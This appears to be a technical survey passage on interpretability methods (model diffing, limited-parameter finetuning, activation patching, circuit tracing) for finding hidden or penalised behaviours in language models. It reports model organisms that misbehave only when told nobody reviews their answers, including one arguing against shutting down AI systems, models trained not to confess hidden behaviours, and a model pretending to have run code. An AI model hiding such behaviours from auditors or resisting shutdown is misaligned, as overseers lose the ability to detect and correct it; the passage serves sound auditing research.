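Probes and lenses examine one model at a time. Researchers who also have a copy of the model from before the penalty can compare the two and look only at what the training changed. Researchers can also retrain the penalised model to see how easily the old behaviour returns, provided they have examples of the behaviour and can change the weights. Neither method requires a guess about where in the network to look.

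### What a difference contains

Researchers call this kind of comparison *model diffing*. They can compare the weights directly, although finetuning tends to leave these close to where they started. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sums up earlier work as showing that it mostly adjusts circuits the model already has. More often they run both models on the same text and subtract the activations at the same layer and token:

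$$\delta = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}.$$

A small example shows what $\delta$ can and cannot reveal. Suppose a neuron with key vector $(1,1)$ and value vector $v$ promotes insults. Before training with the penalty, the stream on a rude prompt is $(2,1)$, so the match is 3 and the neuron adds $3v$. Training changes an earlier layer, and the stream on that prompt becomes $(2,-3)$. The match is now $-1$, so the neuron adds nothing. Just before the neuron's layer, $\delta=(0,-4)$, which is the shift that turned the neuron off. Just after that layer, $\delta=(0,-4)-3v$, which combines the shift and the negative of the neuron's missing output in a single vector.

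On a polite prompt, the neuron is inactive both before and after training, and $\delta$ is $(0,-4)$ in both places. A comparison on ordinary text would therefore find what the training added but miss the carrier. A list of changed weights would do the same, because the neuron's key and value did not change.

### Traces of narrow finetuning

Activation differences have worked best on models trained on narrow data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known behaviour so that they can check whether a method finds it. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret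 word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the model from before finetuning and the model from after it on 10,000 samples of web text that have nothing to do with the behaviour.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the activations at each of the first five tokens, and average over the samples.
3. Turn each average difference into words. The logit lens is one way. Another, called Patchscope, inserts the difference into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat each word, so that the model tends to name whatever the vector represents.
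4. Steer the finetuned model with the average difference while it answers ordinary requests, and see what it writes about.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the finetuning, depending on the model and the type of organism. When Minder and colleagues steered the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its output was about a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

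They then gave these results to an AI agent and let it put five prompts to both models. The agent worked out the broad aim of the finetuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents had more trouble with the details. The agent with the activation differences earned one of the top two grades for 30% of organisms, and the chat-only agent did so for 1%.

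The differences also affect what the models compute. Minder and colleagues replaced the finetuned model's component along the average difference with the original model's component, leaving everything else unchanged. This worsened predictions on the finetuning data in all three models they tested, and by much more than the same replacement along differences between random pairs of activations. On ordinary web text, it improved predictions in two of the three. They suspect overfitting, since a model trained only on documents about cake can lower its loss by representing cake on every input.

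This explanation implies limits on what the method can do for penalised behaviours. When Minder and colleagues mixed as much ordinary text into the training as there was finetuning data, the agent's average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Developers usually impose penalties during that broad training, while teaching the model thousands of unrelated things. All 33 organisms had also learned to do something new, so a readable difference pointed to the new behaviour, whereas a difference left by a penalty might point only to apologies and caution.

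### Comparing what the models write

Comparing only the models' outputs takes fewer resources. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts and tested two ways of finding systematic differences. In the simple method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and the program groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. In the other, a separate model reads both sets of answers, and a sparse autoencoder picks out features that are active more often on one set. On 500 new prompts, the two methods did about equally well at predicting which model would show a given difference. The simple method described behaviour ("provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful"), while the sparse autoencoder method often described connecting words and punctuation.

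These results don't contradict Minder and colleagues, because neither method examines the internals of the models under comparison. But any internal method should do better than these two when the behaviour is visible. Both methods detected that one test model had learned to give risky financial advice, but missed that another, a version of Gemma 2, had learned to assume that the user was a woman. That assumption never appeared in the answers to those prompts, so comparing the answers could not have revealed it. Penalised behaviours are more like the second case, since the penalty is meant to keep them out of the output.

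*Crosscoders* compare the internal activations of two models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations together, so that each feature can be shared or belong to only one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and checks relevant features by steering. *Delta-Crosscoder* is designed to recover features that narrow finetuning has introduced. For a penalised behaviour, however, the relevant features may not be among those unique to one model. If training has bypassed or gated a carrier without damaging it, the carrier's features exist in both models and the crosscoder will class them as shared. It would be more informative to compare how often those features are active in each model.

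### Partisanship in Llama: cut or weakened?

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares a model before and after broad training. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B completes "Abortion access in America should be" by calling it a right. The Instruct version, which Meta trained with several rounds of supervised finetuning, selection of good answers and DPO, calls the topic complex and lists arguments on each side. Tam concludes that the training kept the model's partisan direction, compressed the variation along it and cut its link to the output.

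The direction comes from a companion paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), which trained a logistic regression probe to tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress by their tweets. The probe used the Instruct model's activations at layer 18 and had an AUC of 0.935 on held-out tweets. A prompt's partisan score is $w\cdot h$, where $w$ is the probe's direction. Over 84 prompts, the base model's scores ranged from $-0.5$ to $1.253$, and the Instruct model's from $-0.011$ to $0.388$. The standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

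The compression along this direction is large, but Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship, because the probe was trained only on the Instruct model. A probe trained on the base model would show whether both versions represent partisanship along the same direction. The Instruct model clearly has such a direction, but without that test, the evidence that training kept it from the base model is incomplete.

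Tam also examined five sparse autoencoder features that respond to political content, such as attacks on President Biden. All five were active on a few of the prompts in the base model but were zero on every prompt in the Instruct model, which Tam takes to mean that they were completely inactive there. But this autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero, so a political feature that was still weakly active but ranked 65th would also show as zero.

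The claim that the link was severed depends on steering. Tam added a feature's direction $d$ to the stream at layer 18, at strengths up to 6, while each model completed 12 prompts. With the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model described what they are designed to do. The partisan score rose by the same amount in both, which Tam interprets as the representation still moving while the text no longer follows. The equal rise is guaranteed by arithmetic, however:

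$$w\cdot(h+\alpha d)-w\cdot h=\alpha\,w\cdot d.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $h$, so the result would be the same for any two models. The only evidence for a severed link is therefore that the Instruct model's text stayed balanced.

The model stayed balanced under a fairly small push. At strength 6, the anti-Biden feature raised the partisan score by 1.46, while the full direction $w$ raised it by 12. *The Neutral Mask* reports the score shifts for the full direction but not the texts the models wrote under it. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered the same Instruct model along the full direction on 150 prompts, with pushes of 15–30% of the stream's length. Pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by promising every American comprehensive insurance. Pushed right, it predicted a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed the prediction to a real congressman. The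 effect was unreliable, and a push to the right still produced an argument against repealing Obamacare. But if the link had been cut, pushing along the direction should not have reversed the model's stance on anything.

These results fit a weakened link better than a severed one. Even in the feature experiments, Tam noticed that the Instruct model framed the diversity programmes slightly differently when the steering changed from one feature to the other.

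A gate is also possible. In the examples from *The Amplifying Mirror*, the Instruct model continues the sentence as a base model would, while in those from *The Neutral Mask* it replies like an assistant, with a definition or a list. If the two studies formatted their prompts differently, the neutral style may depend on the model treating the prompt as a conversation, and steering may have worked where the model did not do so. A better test would steer both models along the full direction, in both formats, at a range of strengths measured relative to the length of the stream. If the link were severed, the Instruct model's output would not change with steering strength. If it were only weakened, the output would change less steeply than the base model's. A slope that depended on the format would suggest a gate. Random directions of the same size would serve as a control.

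### Wrappers and revival

In the main experiment behind the "wrapper" idea, Jain and colleagues taught a small transformer to count how often certain letters occur in a string, mostly the letter *a*. They then finetuned it to count *b* instead, on strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. The model could learn to count *b*, or it could keep counting *a* and add one, in which case "add one" is the wrapper.

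They looked for the wrapper in three ways:

- **Pruning.** They searched for the neurons whose removal most improved counting *a*. After gentle finetuning, at a hundredth of the original learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count *a*, and the ability to count *b* declined.
- **Probing.** A linear probe could still read the number of *a*'s from the intermediate layers, although the model no longer gave that number as its answer.
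- **Reverse finetuning.** They trained the model to count *a* again. It reached perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps, while a control model that had originally learned only to count *b* took about 4,500 and needed a higher learning rate.

Pruning gives the most specific evidence because it identifies particular neurons that were suppressing the old ability. But the result depends on the set-up. The old ability was useful for the new task, so finetuning favoured keeping it. In a related experiment with a higher learning rate and no fixed relation between the two letters, finetuning did change the underlying computation. A penalty on insults might not favour keeping the mechanism that produces them.

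Jain and colleagues tested something closer to a penalty, using small language models trained on children's stories. They finetuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control had never seen stories with twists in its original training. Some of the finetuned models still wrote twists in 31–69% of their stories before retraining, so their advantage over the control proves little. The fairest comparison is with two models that started at the control's level. Both went through a procedure combining filtering of the training data with randomisation, at different learning rates.

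| Model | Twists at the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Finetuned, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The finetuned models relearned faster, but their margin after 30 steps is less certain than it looks. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each may come from only 16 stories. The control eventually caught up, so learning speed distinguishes the models only if it is measured early enough.

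A penalised behaviour may also return quickly because finetuning on almost anything moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes that language models are "elastic", meaning that after alignment on a large dataset, a simple operation with a much smaller one can bring them back close to their original state. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), reversing alignment produced a lower training loss than aligning the model had, and larger models deteriorated faster at first. If so, the fast return of one penalised behaviour is weak evidence about that behaviour in particular. Comparison with a control model that never had the behaviour can't rule out this explanation, because the control has no such behaviour to return to. Researchers also need to retrain the same model on other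 behaviours and see whether those appear just as quickly.

### Limited-parameter finetuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use both kinds of control. Because retraining can itself teach a behaviour, they also make learning harder. They finetune a model on blatant examples of a behaviour, usually for 100 steps, but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. (In the larger models, these belong to a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that engineers add to a model and train in place of its original weights.) Another language model scores the answers to new prompts, and the result is the *recovered elicitability*

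$$R(p)=\frac{e(p)}{e(1)},$$

where $e(p)$ is the score after training a fraction $p$ of the parameters and $e(1)$ the score after training all of them. If a model scores 30 with 5% of the parameters and 60 with all of them, the ratio is 0.5. A model with a hidden tendency should reach a high ratio at a small $p$. If $p$ is too small nothing learns, and if it is too large everything does.

The first tests used five model organisms made from Qwen3-8B. Each misbehaved only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. One agreed with flawed reasoning, one left out obvious risks, one stopped partway through a list of tasks, one argued against shutting down AI systems, and one recommended tempting short-term choices. Each had a control trained to behave well under every system prompt. Kane and colleagues first tried ten prompting attacks meant to get a model to admit to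 its pattern of misbehaviour or describe it, but these failed to distinguish the organisms from their controls. Telling the organisms that nobody would review their answers would have exposed them, but an auditor would have had to know to try it.

Limited-parameter finetuning did not require such knowledge. The 450 training examples never mentioned oversight, yet with 5% of parameters trained, every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. The gap was usually largest between 3% and 10%. The controls had been trained to behave well even without oversight, which might have slowed their learning of the opposite and widened the gap. A second experiment, in which Kane and colleagues trained each organism on all five behaviours, helps address this. Four of the five organisms learned their own behaviour almost as fully with 5% of parameters as with all of them, but did not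 do so for the other four behaviours. The exception was the organism that left lists unfinished, a behaviour that was hard for all five models to learn.

The next test used models that other researchers had built for the AuditBench suite, which are also trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. Kane and colleagues had registered a screen in advance, which required the behaviour to appear on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than in plain Qwen3-14B. Seven of 13 candidates passed. The method separated all seven from Qwen3-14B, most clearly at 10–20% of LoRA parameters. It used 200 examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly. For a model that invented citations, the examples added a wrong author to a real paper. This is encouraging because an auditor will rarely guess a behaviour exactly. But the screen removed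 the models with the least visible behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia, and these are the ones an auditor would most need help with. Plain Qwen3-14B also had none of the extra training, so the AuditBench models may learn odd behaviours faster in general.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a released model in which nobody planted a behaviour. An automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts on which it pretends to have run code, but none that made it lash out at the user in about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs in about 920,000. The model scored at most 1 out of 100 on each of the three behaviours before Kane and colleagues finetuned it on 500 examples of each. With 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for pretending to run code (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for the other two. Lashing out first appeared at 10% of parameters, with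 a ratio of 0.24, and recommending drugs at 15%, with a ratio of 0.11.

In Gemma3-27b-it, the hidden tendency was to express distress after repeated failures. When 5% of parameters were trained, the ratio was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for two behaviours that Kane and colleagues had no reason to expect, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in nearly every sentence. However, the ratio does not subtract Gemma's distress score before any finetuning, which was already 15. The score was 35 after training 5% of the parameters and 39 after training all of them, so the share of the increase recovered was $20/24$, or 0.83. With full finetuning, the score had peaked at 61 after 20 steps. Measured against that peak, the share is only $20/46$, or 0.43. Both shares are still well above the ratios for Greek and birds, but the exact figure depends heavily on when training stops.

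The Greek result also shows that a low ratio doesn't mean the model lacks the ability. Gemma's ratio was zero, but it learned to answer in Greek when more parameters were available. Since 100 steps on 450 examples are hardly enough to teach a model the language, it must already have had the ability. Qwen, similarly, can presumably write an angry sentence. As Kane and colleagues intend, the method measures how close a behaviour is to what the model already tends to do, so a ratio of zero doesn't mean that training has erased the carrier. A penalty strong enough to push a behaviour far from the model's defaults could produce the same ratio while leaving the carrier intact.

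A high ratio is more informative, although the control behaviours may differ from the target in other ways. Pretending to have run code only requires adding a plausible line of output to an otherwise normal answer. Recommending hard drugs goes against much of the model's safety training, so it might take more parameters to learn even if Qwen had a hidden tendency to do it. Controls matched for difficulty and for how heavily developers penalise them would strengthen the comparison. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

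Even a correct positive result does not locate the circuit. The method updates a random sample of parameters from across the adapter, so their positions are uninformative. Updating one layer at a time might narrow the search, but it would find where a small change releases the behaviour, which could be the gate. The method also does not reveal the condition under which the behaviour appears. Kane and colleagues could detect that a model neglected risks without learning that it did so only when it believed nobody was checking.

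## Finding causes: activation patching, ablation and circuit tracing

Retraining does not identify the components that produce a hidden behaviour. The most common way to find them is activation patching, which needs two runs that differ in one known respect.

### Activation patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with a question of fact:

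1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. This is the intact run.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output. This is the altered run.
3. Repeat the altered run, but replace one component's activation with the value saved from the intact run.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. The usual measure is the *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and here $L$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

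$$E=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{altered}}}{L_{\text{intact}}-L_{\text{altered}}}.$$

Suppose $L$ is 3.0 in the intact run, $-1.0$ in the altered run and 2.0 after patching. Then $E=(2.0+1.0)/(3.0+1.0)=0.75$, so the patch restores three quarters of the difference between the runs. The effects of separate patches need not add up to one, so this doesn't mean that the component is responsible for three quarters of the difference.

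A patch can reveal only components whose activity differs between the two runs, so the choice of prompts determines what a researcher can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation locates components that represent the language. Some early studies kept the same prompt and altered one run by adding random noise to the token vectors. In GPT-2 XL, this showed a clear peak in the importance of MLP layers around layer 16, but Zhang and Nanda found that the peak largely disappeared when they swapped one landmark for another. They suspect that the noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and recommend swapping words instead.

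The choice of metric also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. Logit differences avoid this problem, but a patch that simply damages the model will often lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like a success. Checking the two logits separately helps detect this.

Penalised behaviours usually take many tokens, which makes them harder to score. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, scores refusal by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of 17 standard refusals. This is convenient, but it would treat a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful answer as a refusal.

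### Restoring and removing

The procedure above, which researchers call *denoising*, restores an activation from the intact run. It tests whether the component is *sufficient* to bring the behaviour back when everything else comes from the altered run. In *noising*, researchers put an activation from the altered run into the intact run. This removes the component's contribution and tests whether the component is *necessary* when everything else is intact.

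These tests can give opposite results. Suppose heads A and B each respond to a rude context, and a later neuron promotes an insult if either head is active. Let $L$ be the logit of the insult minus that of a polite word. As before, $L$ is 3.0 when both heads are active and $-1.0$ when neither is. The table compares this case with one where the neuron promotes the insult only if both heads are active.

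| Test | $L$ if either head is enough | $L$ if the neuron needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A from the intact run | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Remove A and B from the intact run | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Restore A in the altered run | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Restore A and B in the altered run | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If either head A or head B is enough to activate the neuron, removing one changes nothing because the other is still active. Someone who only removed heads one at a time would conclude that neither was involved. Restoring either head alone brings the insult back completely, so restoring each in turn identifies both. If the neuron needs both heads, restoring one does nothing, and removing one is more informative.

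Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. In *indirect object identification* (IOI), a standard test case, GPT-2 small reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a transformer trained on copying tasks. Restoring part of the second layer's attention recovered one task, although removing that layer's attention left the task largely intact.

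Patching in a component's saved activation can restore a behaviour even when earlier components did the computing, because the activation already reflects everything they did in the intact run. A late head that merely passes on a signal to produce an insult could therefore restore the whole behaviour.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation needs only a value to insert, not a second prompt. Researchers insert zero, the component's average value (mean ablation), or its value on some other input (resample ablation). Zero may be far from anything the component normally produces.

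Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how much these choices can differ. Take two prompts that call for opposite answers, and let $m$ be the midpoint between the component's activations on them. Let $\Delta$ be its activation on the opposite prompt minus its activation on the current one. Inserting the value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes its information about the answer, and $-1$ swaps in its value from the opposite prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on a false one. For the true statement, $m=4$ and $\Delta=-2$. Setting the neuron to 4 removes the information, but setting it to zero gives a dose of $-4$, a signal for "false" four times as strong as that from a real false statement. If this neuron gated a penalised behaviour, zeroing it would push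 the circuit strongly in one direction instead of removing the neuron from it.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* has a more careful design. It uses a probe to select candidate neurons, then replaces each neuron's activation with its average on safe requests. A candidate is confirmed only if this change makes refusal significantly less likely, judged against the same change to 300 control neurons.

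Steering can test whether a direction is sufficient for a behaviour as well as whether it is necessary. Adding the direction should produce the behaviour, and subtracting it should prevent it. Random directions of the same length serve as a control. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) combined steering with patching by running the same prompts with and without a refusal vector. They found that about a tenth of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the vector's effect. However, the model may partly use other pathways when it refuses without an added vector.

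### From components to circuits

Patching one component changes the input to every later component that takes input from it. If patching A changes the output, some later component B may have passed A's signal on, or A may have acted directly while B only amplified its effect. *Path patching* can distinguish these cases by swapping A's contribution to B's input alone, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum. For a penalised behaviour, this could show that a suspected gate depends on a suspected detector. If changing only the detector's contribution to the gate's input doesn't change the gate's output, something else must be controlling the gate.

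A large model has far too many components and connections to patch one by one. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If $M$ is the measure and a patch would change an activation $a$ by $\delta$, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta.$$

This works well when the measure changes roughly in proportion to the patch, but it can fail badly for a bypassed carrier. In the earlier example, the neuron with key vector $(1,1)$ promoted insults until training moved the stream from $(2,1)$ to $(2,-3)$, which lowered the neuron's match from 3 to $-1$. If its activation function sets negative numbers to zero, patching the old stream back in would raise the neuron's coefficient from 0 to 3, but the gradient at $(2,-3)$ is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. *Integrated gradients* reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several points between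 the two states. With ten evenly spaced steps, the estimate is 3.2. Most current models use smoother activation functions, so the gradient at $(2,-3)$ would be small instead of zero, but an estimate from that gradient alone would still be far too low.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a way to flag such errors. With $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, they compute

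$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|},$$

which compares the largest term that the estimate leaves out with the estimate itself. A value near 1 means that the estimate could be wrong even about the sign. The researcher can then correct only the components with high values. On Llama-3.1-8B, the multi-step version of their correction reduced the error by up to 82%, while integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. In the example above, the second derivative at the starting point is zero too, so a single correction would not help. The multi-step version evaluates both derivatives again along the way and would pick up the neuron once it became active.

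Automated circuit discovery uses these tools to reduce a whole model to the connections that matter. The model becomes a graph, in which heads and MLP layers are nodes and edges show which outputs each one reads. One algorithm, ACDC, patches edges in turn and removes those with the least effect. Others score all the edges with gradients and keep the best. In *MechRL* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses which edges of GPT-2 small to remove. The researcher then judges the circuit by its *faithfulness*. Cheng and colleagues use a common definition:

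$$F=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the measure for the full model, $m(C)$ the measure with everything outside the circuit patched away, and $m(\emptyset)$ the measure with every edge patched away. If these are 3.0, 2.4 and $-1.0$, the faithfulness is $3.4/4.0=0.85$.

A whole head or MLP layer may do several jobs at once, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits out of features instead. *Attribution graphs*, which come from Anthropic's work on circuit tracing, also use features. Researchers first train *transcoders*, networks that reproduce the output of the MLP layers from their input through a small number of active features. For a given prompt, they then proceed as follows:

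1. Record which features are active, and add an error term wherever the transcoders fail to reproduce the model's own MLP output.
2. Fix the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from this run, so that each feature's input becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features.
3. Connect each pair of features with a weight equal to the earlier feature's activation times the match between what it writes and what the later one reads, and drop the weak connections.
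4. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes a substitute for the model. In Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best set of transcoders had a token accuracy of 59%. Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders may miss a rare penalised behaviour, which would then be in the error terms, where nobody can interpret it.

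Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attended to particular words, only what it copied from them. This is a problem when a gate works by changing which words a head attends to. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, now supports a version for Qwen3-1.7B that also has features for attention, and it lists the features that made a head attend to a position. *Circuit-Tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, describes an open-source library that researchers can use to produce and test graphs.

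### Locating a penalised behaviour

The two users who ask which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas need the same chemistry, but one wants to stay safe and the other wants to hurt a neighbour. Patching between their prompts will therefore tend to find the detector and the gate, but it may miss the carrier. If the model retrieves the product names in both runs and withholds them in one, the carrier's activity is the same in both, so patching it does nothing. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between a question about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden won't find the components that make the answer a country.

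Patching between models runs the same prompt through a model before and after training and copies activations from one version into the other. This finds what training changed, but the results are easy to over-interpret. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Copying the Instruct model's hidden states into the base model made the preferred answers more likely, mostly in the middle layers, and Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localised there. But the hidden state at layer 8 contains everything the earlier layers have written, so a peak at layer 8 doesn't mean that training changed layer 8. A regression in the same study does single out that layer, but with a negative coefficient, which would mean that larger changes there went with smaller gains.

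Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, has a better way to assign a change to early or late layers. Zhou builds all four combinations of early and late layers from the base model B and the trained model D. If $Y(U,L)$ is the logit difference with early layers from $U$ and late layers from $L$, then

$$C=[Y(D,D)-Y(D,B)]-[Y(B,D)-Y(B,B)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the trained late layers when they follow trained early layers, and the second is their effect when they follow the base model's early layers. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, these effects averaged 2.44 and 0.76 logits, so the trained late layers had less than a third of the effect without the early layers they were trained with. But in a model trained on mathematics, the two effects were nearly equal on mathematical prompts, at 3.28 and 3.43.

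Zhou then trained models to give identical responses either to plain instructions or to meaningless codes such as "::DAX::". Using codes raised $C$ by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Such codes resemble triggers, so the result suggests that when a penalty or a planted behaviour depends on a newly learned trigger, a gate in the late layers may have little effect without the detector that training built earlier in the network.

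Patching can also separate changes in the detector from changes in how the model uses it. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes could tell the two kinds of text apart in every comparison of interest, but the models' answers did so poorly, and post-training made them worse on average. For two models, Laubrock also swapped activations between checkpoints from successive stages of training. From the middle layers onward, swapping activations at positions after the text transferred the change in answers, but swapping those at the text itself did not. This fits a detector that still works but no longer informs the answer correctly. The same experiment would work for a penalised behaviour, although this study tested a judgement.

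Activation patching and weight patching can locate the effect of training in different components. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy a component's weights from one model to the other and leave its input alone. In the example of the bypassed neuron, copying its old activation into the penalised model brings the insult back, but copying its old weights does nothing because they never changed. Copying the earlier layer's weights restores the insult, because that is where training moved the stream. If training had erased the neuron's value vector instead, copying the neuron's own weights would have been enough. Using both kinds of patch could therefore distinguish an erased carrier from a bypassed one. Sun and colleagues have so far applied the method to instruction following, where the weights that mattered were mostly in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers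 collected and routed the signal.

A patch between models can also work without anyone knowing what the patched directions represent. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that patching 16 directions in which the two models differed at one layer gave a base model 91–94% of its finetuned version's performance. Those directions therefore contain most of what the later layers need. Patching coordinates chosen for their mathematical structure raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%.

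To show that a component is the carrier, a researcher needs to intervene in both directions. Activating the component in the penalised model should produce the behaviour on prompts where the behaviour had disappeared, and removing it should stop the behaviour wherever it still occurs, such as in the model from before the penalty. A gate can also pass both tests, because opening it allows the behaviour and closing it stops it. If the gate works by switching the carrier on, the researcher can tell the two apart by intervening on both at once. Ablating the carrier still stops the behaviour when the gate is forced open, and activating the carrier still produces the behaviour when the gate is closed.

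### Self-repair

The failure of single removals in GPT-2 small is an example of *self-repair*, in which later components compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one appeared to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without help from later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount varied greatly between prompts. Perhaps 30% came from the final normalisation, which rescales what remains in the stream. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

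Ahmad and colleagues think the behaviour does have a main component. In their account, other components counteract it all the time, rather than taking over when it is removed. Ablating the main component therefore also eliminates their opposing contributions. Suppose the main component adds 2.0 to the logit difference and a later *counterweight* always subtracts half of that, so together they contribute 1.0. Ablating the main component reduces both contributions to zero, so the logit difference falls by only 1.0 even though the component's direct effect is 2.0.

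Ahmad and colleagues studied four models judging whether statements were true. Of 81 later directions, 68 changed their contribution in proportion to the dose applied to the main component, and 52 of these were counterweights. This share may not generalise, because they chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. A linear response in this task also doesn't rule out backups that switch on in other tasks. But the account is testable, and it raises a problem for work on penalties, because a counterweight that holds an insult back by opposing the carrier might be mistaken for a backup that helps to produce the insult.

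A practical remedy from Gong and colleagues is to measure the effect of ablating each component with and without the main components in place, then rank components by how much the effect grows when the main ones are removed. On the GPT-2 task, this identified the eight known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The researcher must already know the main components. Still, if ablating a suspected component leaves the behaviour intact, it makes sense to repeat the search with that component removed before concluding that it isn't involved.

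### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Patching a single direction is more precise than patching a whole component, but it can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $(x,y)$, and later components read only $y$. The activation is $(1,0)$ on prompt A and $(-1,0)$ on prompt B. The number $x$ differs between the prompts but has no effect, while $y$ could have an effect but is the same for both. Now patch from A into B along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

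$$h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1).$$

The patch has used variation in $x$ to change $y$ from 0 to 1, which activates a pathway that neither prompt uses. The output therefore changes as if $v$ represented the difference between the prompts. Copying the whole activation would give $(1,0)$ and leave the output unchanged.

This comparison with the whole activation is a useful check. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. In the example, patching along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ changes $y$ by $-1$, which cancels the effect of $v$.

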